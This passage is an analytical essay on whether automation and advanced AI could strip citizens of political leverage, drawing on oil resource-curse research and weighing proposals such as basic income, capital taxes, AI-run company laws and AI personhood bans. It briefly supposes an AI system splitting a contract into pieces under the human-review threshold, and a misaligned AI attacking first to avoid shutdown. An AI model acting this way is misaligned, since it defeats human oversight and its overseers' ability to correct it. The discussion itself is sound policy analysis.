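The most direct evidence for the theory comes from countries whose oil began to run out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) found that 33 of 36 such countries were more democratic ten years after production peaked. Many countries were becoming more democratic anyway, but the gain in these countries exceeded the trend by an average of 9 percentage points after 15 years, and by about 20 points for larger producers.

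Other studies find no resource curse. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used three measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil on any of them. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, citing work by Thad Dunning, reports that Latin America's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Mexico and Indonesia became democracies at the end of the last century despite their oil.

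In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) argued more narrowly that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The evidence for this since about 1980 is fairly good. There is much weaker evidence that oil money destroys democracies, which is the claim that matters most to people who live in one.

### Norway and the Gulf

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway's government also still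 gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs Norwegians to work. Its success is therefore good evidence that a democracy can handle a windfall, but not that a democracy can last once it no longer needs its people to work.

Autocracies with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler throughout. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who report these figures, argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

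Drago and Laine accept this but expect it to fail with advanced AI, since surveillance would reveal a revolt early and armed drones could put it down. They add that a ruler who shares money out of fear can stop when he is no longer afraid. Omanis live far better than Equatorial Guineans, but neither population could vote its ruler out.

The smaller Gulf states are hard to explain with a simple version of the theory, in which being needed as a worker brings rights. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work, so they should have more rights than the citizens. Instead, the state can deport them, while it looks after the citizens, many of whom have comfortable government jobs. Duvenaud describes something similar in Saudi Arabia, where relatives of princes hold make-work posts that they can lose if they cause trouble. Citizenship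 and family ties can evidently protect people's income even when their labour isn't needed, but in these countries those ties haven't given people much power over the government.

### Pensioners, children and the draft

Roughly half of all Americans, counting children and pensioners, have no paid job. Pensioners are among the most powerful voters in most democracies, and people too disabled ever to work can also vote. So democracies don't give out rights in proportion to what each person produces.

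A defender of the theory can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so a government that took away pensioners' votes would anger people it still needs. That deterrent would disappear if nobody worked. Children are also a poor counterexample, because they have no political power. Adults protect them, usually out of love, and give them no say in how. The argument about pensioners is weaker for people who have never been able to work, since few workers expect to join them. Their right to vote suggests that many people believe in equal rights for their own sake, though a government gives up little by extending those rights to a small minority.

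The American draft is a better test of what happens when a need disappears. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was sending conscripts to Vietnam. Campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, which closely matches Tilly's bargain. The draft ended in 1973, and 18-year-olds have kept the vote for more than 50 years. People who win rights because a government needs them can keep those rights after the need ends, at least while the government still wants volunteers and taxpayers.

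### Whether voters would act in time

People will lose their leverage gradually, so while most of them still work, they could vote for laws that protect them later. Duvenaud doubts that voting would achieve much. He expects every politician to promise to save jobs but none to have a workable way to slow automation, so voters would be disappointed each time. He also points out that governments seldom hold votes on matters they consider vital, and that no country held a referendum on building nuclear weapons.

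Governments may have more control than he suggests. The United States took Fable 5 out of service within hours in June 2026, although preserving jobs for decades would be much harder than keeping a model from foreigners for 19 days. Voters could also protect themselves without stopping automation, by putting limits on automated police into a constitution or making it harder to change who can vote.

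Aligned AI advisers could help people foresee what will happen, and Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. But he doubts that governments would let the public use AI that was very good at organising protests. He also thinks people can foresee a disaster and still fail to agree on how to stop it, as they did before the First World War.

Duvenaud's claim that competition would force governments to take rights away is the weakest part of his argument. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, doubted that pressure from other countries would outweigh people's interest in defending their rights. Duvenaud accepted that leaders might avoid such a race if they saw it coming and coordinated early enough. Elections cost little to run, so any large expense would come from what voters asked for. Paying every American $20,000 a year would take a little over a fifth of the country's output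 today, but about 2% if the economy were ten times as large. Voters might ask for more as the country got richer, but a government could refuse some of these requests without abolishing elections.

### Whether existing institutions would hold

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions change slowly, but expect incentives to prevail in the long run. They give an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and those warriors dominated the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power then spread more widely and economic inequality fell. States that kept the old system risked losing to those that had changed.

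Duvenaud tells a similar story about Prussia, taken from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed capable soldiers, even though the elite disliked the idea. But schooling didn't bring political equality for a very long time. From 1849 to 1918, Prussia still gave men who paid more tax a larger say in elections to its parliament. Assyria likewise equipped large armies with iron weapons and remained a brutal monarchy. New weapons seem to change which groups a ruler has to satisfy, but whether those groups get rights also depends on politics.

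States also compete less fiercely than firms. A bookkeeping firm with high costs closes within a few years, while badly run countries last for generations. Few countries have disappeared through conquest since 1945, and when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, other countries drove it out. A democracy that was slightly less efficient than its rivals could therefore survive for a long time, especially with allies.

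Venezuela is a warning against relying on long-standing democratic habits to protect people's political power. It had competitive elections for about 40 years, longer than many of today's democracies have, and then lost them under governments that controlled a great deal of oil money, though oil was not the only cause.

### States that need nobody

Every state so far, however much oil it had, has needed human soldiers, police and officials. Saudi Arabia can do without most of its citizens' taxes, but it still needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries. The studies of oil therefore measure what happens when a government needs its people somewhat less. They can't show whether the effect keeps growing steadily as the need falls to zero, or whether citizens keep most of their influence until machines replace the last soldiers and then lose it suddenly.

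The comparison with oil-rich countries could also exaggerate the danger. Oil money often arrived in poor countries with weak institutions, while much of the profit from AI is going to companies in the United States, an old and rich democracy. Nobody has yet observed such a democracy with most of its people without jobs and so unable to strike.

Duvenaud thinks people's political power will most likely weaken gradually before something sudden happens, such as a coup. Today, someone who declares himself president on the radio still has to persuade the army, and people who know a soldier can call and ask whether it's true. If a few administrators controlled an army of robots, there would be no soldiers to persuade, and hardly anyone outside that group could find out who was in charge.

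## Proposals for keeping people in control

People who still have votes and jobs could use that leverage now to protect themselves later. Most proposals mainly protect people's income, their say over the economy, or their ability to leave a supplier. Which protection people should ask for depends on what they expect to lose. A monthly payment would help a laid-off bookkeeper, but it wouldn't help a baker move her accounts to another supplier. For that she would need a right to switch.

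### Basic income and taxes on automation

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* traces the idea to Thomas Paine, who proposed in 1797 to give every citizen a lump sum from a tax on inherited land. Several heads of AI companies now support a basic income.

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) finds that AI profits could in theory pay for a universal basic income even if AI created no new jobs, depending on how much more productive AI is than earlier automation. A government would still have to collect the money and keep paying it out.

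Alaska's experience shows that a government can cut such a payment. The state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half to save money, and the state's Supreme Court ruled that he could. A candidate who promised bigger dividends won the next election, but the legislature has usually paid less than he wanted. Alaskans had jobs and votes throughout, whereas people with no other income would suffer far more from such a cut and might have less power to reverse it. Writing the payment into a constitution would help if someone could make the government obey it.

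A basic income also leaves firms with the same reasons to replace people. In the example based on *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm gained $6,000 for each worker it replaced, because its rivals bore most of the lost sales. If the government taxed profits at 50% to fund a basic income, the firm would still gain $3,000. The firm would keep its workers if it were charged more than $6,000 for each one it replaced.

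Another reason to slow automation, according to Beraja and Zorzi, is that workers who lose their jobs can't easily borrow to get through the bad years. In their model, firms automate considerably faster than is best, and slowing down raises welfare by about 4%. Slowing down helps even when the government provides generous social insurance. But a country that taxes automation makes its exports more expensive, so it may lose the jobs to foreign AI-run firms.

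### Owning a share

Owning shares in AI companies would give people a claim on profits that doesn't depend on each year's budget. According to Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*, Donald Trump has been considering taking shares from leading AI companies for the government, and Senator Bernie Sanders has his own plan for public stakes.

A fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. Paying 340 million Americans $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. At a return of 4%, that would take a fund of about $102 trillion, roughly 50 times the size of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. If automation raised returns to 20%, about $20 trillion would be enough. A fund is therefore much more promising for sharing the gains of a boom already under way than for preparing for one.

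A public fund doesn't automatically give citizens a say, because officials would vote the shares. It could weaken democracy if Andersen and Ross are right that oil began to harm democracy once governments relied on its profits. Giving the shares to individuals avoids this, but some people would sell them, and in an economy without wages they could never earn the money to buy them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. They also favor making it easier for small investors to pool their savings and for fast-growing firms to go public.

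### A tax on capital that could move abroad

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, to stop inequality from growing without limit. They would tax capital itself, not just the income from it, because they want to spread power as well as money. They expect this to be easier in one respect than redistribution is today, because a fully automated economy would not need to reward people for working hard.

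The tax would also discourage saving, which does more harm once machines can do all the work, because less saving then means permanently slower growth. Trammell and Patel would therefore tax large inheritances especially heavily. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less.

The most serious problem is that owners can move their capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after around a decade. If it earns 100%, this takes less than a year.

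Full automation would make moving easier in other ways too. When machines become obsolete quickly, owners replace them sooner and can put the replacements anywhere. Robot factories don't need a skilled local workforce, and might eventually operate at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction. Today's tax havens have small economies, so other countries can pressure them, but a haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

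In Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a country that imports its AI gradually loses its tax base as ownership of its capital moves abroad. A wealth tax on the country's own residents can't reach the new owners.

Taxing land would avoid capital flight, but natural resources earn too little of the world's income for this to replace a tax on capital. Taxing what people buy is more practical, because customers move less readily than machines. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, returned as equal payments, wouldn't discourage saving in a fully automated economy. A single country could use it to fund a basic income, but the largest fortunes would keep growing.

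Albrecht disputes that a global capital tax is essentially the only way to limit inequality. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* finds that, in the long run, workers do best if the government taxes capital more heavily than labour and uses the money for a partial basic income. During the transition, though, lower capital taxes are slightly better for them. Workers gain only 0.7%, compared with 21.6% for business owners, so a government that wanted to limit inequality might reasonably give up that gain.

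### A person who has to approve

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, already requires corporate directors to be human. Some people want to go further and require human approval for each major decision. In September 2026, more than 30 Argentine organisations asked their Senate to make companies document and obtain human authorisation before any significant corporate act taken with AI, according to Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026).

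A bill from Argentina's government would let AI systems run companies, and one version would make human shareholders optional. President Javier Milei argues that a defined legal category would make such companies easier to regulate. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that removing a clearly accountable human creates the kind of gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

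The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) explains that even the most autonomous kind of company in the bill needs a human legal representative and a founder with unlimited liability for its initial obligations. These rules make people legally responsible for the company but don't necessarily give them control of it. The lawyer Pablo Serdán, quoted in Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, doubts that courts could easily show that a named human was at fault for what an algorithm did.

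The original academic proposal behind the bill included insurance, an off switch and a human committee that shared liability. The bill specifies none of these. In August, the leader of the governing party's senators said she wanted to require identifiable humans. The bill was still before the Senate around early October, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

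Delaware is considering a more cautious experiment. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company that an AI agent manages from day to day. One person or firm must keep it adequately funded, and it must keep a log of its activities. Officials could suspend it, and the whole programme would end after 30 months unless legislators renewed it, which makes it much easier to stop than a programme they would have to repeal. Nay runs the company leading the project and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so both have a stake in it.

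Requiring human approval keeps people in control only if the approver has time to review decisions and reject them. A director who receives 300 decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If she sees only contracts above $10,000, the AI system can split a $45,000 contract into five that fall below the threshold. A firm that gives her enough time will be slower than its rivals, and in Critch's story this pressure led boards to stop checking. A law that binds every firm in a market removes that disadvantage at home, but not against competitors abroad.

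### Bars on AI personhood

Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after April 21. Bills were also pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri as of June.

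The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill to prohibit AI personhood mainly wants to stop companies from blaming their software, for example when a self-driving car crashes (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). Ohio's bill goes further and would bar AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Ohio Legislative Service Commission, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). The Ohio bill was still in a House committee in spring 2026.

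The Regulatory Review objects that these laws settle the question permanently, although scientists might learn more about whether AI systems have experiences. It suggests requiring legislators to renew each ban after, say, ten years. The bans would still stop companies from shifting blame in the meantime.

For control of the economy, the bigger weakness of a ban on AI personhood is that a company is already a legal person, so the AI system running it doesn't need to be one. A ban on personhood alone would therefore change nothing in the bookkeeping country. Ohio's ban on AI leaders might, but a firm could appoint a human chief executive who approved whatever the system proposed. The ban on AI systems owning property matters more, because Davidson's argument that profits would go to people depends on it.

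### Human owners or property for AI

*How to Count AIs* proposes letting AI systems run companies, called A-corps, as long as each has a publicly registered human owner. The owner gives the AI manager a digital key, which works like an unforgeable signature. The manager can issue more limited keys to other AI systems, such as a key that allows spending of up to $100. Anyone who deals with an A-corp can check the key against a public registry, and a transaction above the limit fails, like a credit card payment over the card's limit.

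If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the key back to the company and its owner. Owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, though courts could make them pay more if they had underfunded the company or used it for fraud. Firms that wanted to hide would not register voluntarily, so the proposal would eventually make registration compulsory and penalise businesses that deal with unregistered AI systems. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some companies that people govern through software, though they wrote those laws for blockchain organisations.

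The A-corp is also supposed to influence the AI system itself. A system needs money and compute to achieve almost any goal. If its company has to pay damages, the system has less of both, so it has a reason to obey the law even if obeying it is not one of its goals.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting AI systems make contracts and own property could make people safer. If a system's goals differ from people's, and people can shut it down or retrain it at any time, it may have reason to attack first. People who expect that have reason to shut it down first. Contract and property rights would let the two sides trade, and both could gain more from years of trade than from a fight. A well-aligned system wouldn't need this incentive, so the argument matters most if alignment fails.

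The two proposals conflict over who gets the money. The owner of an A-corp can take all its assets as dividends and close the company. An AI system that expects this has little to lose by breaking the law. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges the problem in a footnote and suggests that an owner might pay a successful AI manager a "salary" by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals.

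A salary makes the system easier to deter, but it also moves wealth away from people. If an owner lets a system keep $50,000 a year and the system invests it all at 8%, it will have about $29 million after 50 years. The owner could require it to spend the money each year, but then a court would have little to confiscate, and the law would have less control over the system.

Governments could tax A-corps to slow the growth of AI's economic power. *How to Count AIs* suggests that taxes might discourage AI systems less than they discourage people, since the systems may have no use for leisure. Taxation is a reasonable answer while people control the government, but a weaker one if AI-run firms supply most of the government's revenue. Human ownership is safer if AI systems are reasonably well aligned, but property rights for AI look better if the systems aren't and people can't reliably shut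 them down.

### Making it possible to leave

Antitrust authorities can block mergers, break up dominant suppliers and ban contracts that shut out rivals. In September 2025, for example, a US judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its Gemini app. The usual objection to splitting up AI companies is that it wastes money, because each must develop its own model, but customers could pay more under a monopoly. If five equal suppliers shared ten million customers and each spent $1 billion a year on its model, development would cost $500 per customer, compared with $100 for a single supplier. That extra $400 is much less than the almost $1,200 per client that a sole supplier in the bookkeeping example could add to its charge.

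Five bookkeeping firms that rent one model may price alike and fail together, so counting companies isn't enough. *How to Count AIs* suggests that voters could require developers to train their models in different ways. More competition makes it easier for customers to leave, but it can also work against the proposals that protect people's say, because it puts more pressure on each firm to drop slow human checks. A government that promotes competition would need to set minimum checks by law.

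Portability rules make it cheaper to switch providers. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a rival. If a baker would save $100 a year by switching AI bookkeepers, she needs three years to recover the cost of moving her records at $300, but less than four months at $30. Moving the records may not be enough, because a new AI bookkeeper would lack what the old one had learned about her business over the years. Portability also doesn't help her if every other firm uses the same faulty model.

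People may need to take over work from an AI system, which is possible only if some of them can still do it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an attack could disable satellite navigation. An essential industry could likewise keep a reserve of people trained to do its work without AI.

In the bookkeeping country, each working bookkeeper can train three others in a year, so 625 bookkeepers could become 2,500 within a year. To stay in practice, they would need about 25,000 real clients. Serving each client costs $1,800, and AI-run firms charge $1,200, so the government would have to pay the $600 difference, or $15 million a year in total. That is $150 for each of the country's 100,000 businesses, out of the $800 each saves by using AI. Banning AI from bookkeeping would cost each business the whole $800.

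The reserve wouldn't prevent a crisis. If the AI-run firms all stopped, three-quarters of businesses would still initially have no bookkeeper, and the government would have to decide which to help first. But a regulator with 625 bookkeepers could threaten a shutdown more credibly than one with 75, so the reserve would protect people's say as well as their option to leave. It would be hard to keep paying for it through ten or twenty years in which nothing went wrong.

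### What one country can do alone

| Proposal | Mainly protects | If only one country adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Income | Works if the country can tax AI profits or purchases |
| Public stakes in AI companies | Income | Easiest where the companies are based |
| Progressive capital tax | Income and political equality | Capital moves abroad |
| Tax on automation | Income | Exporters lose sales to foreign firms |
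| Human approval for major decisions | A say | Foreign firms without it are faster |
| Ban on AI property | Income and a say | AI systems could own assets elsewhere |
| Antitrust and portability | The option to leave | Works best in a large market |
| Human reserve | The option to leave | Works, at the country's own expense |

The capital tax needs international agreement most. A large market can enforce some of the other rules by applying them to everyone who sells there. Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law has given people a right to human review of many important decisions that computers make about them, such as refusals of credit. The law also applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans. It protects a person who is refused a loan but gives no one control over the lender. If a small country imposed strict rules, though, some AI suppliers might stop selling there.

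American states could adopt several of these proposals on their own. However, Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* examined three years of AI bills in state legislatures and found that they focused on specific near-term issues, with no sign yet of a radical agenda. In a poll it cites, at most 1% of Americans named AI as the most important issue facing the country.
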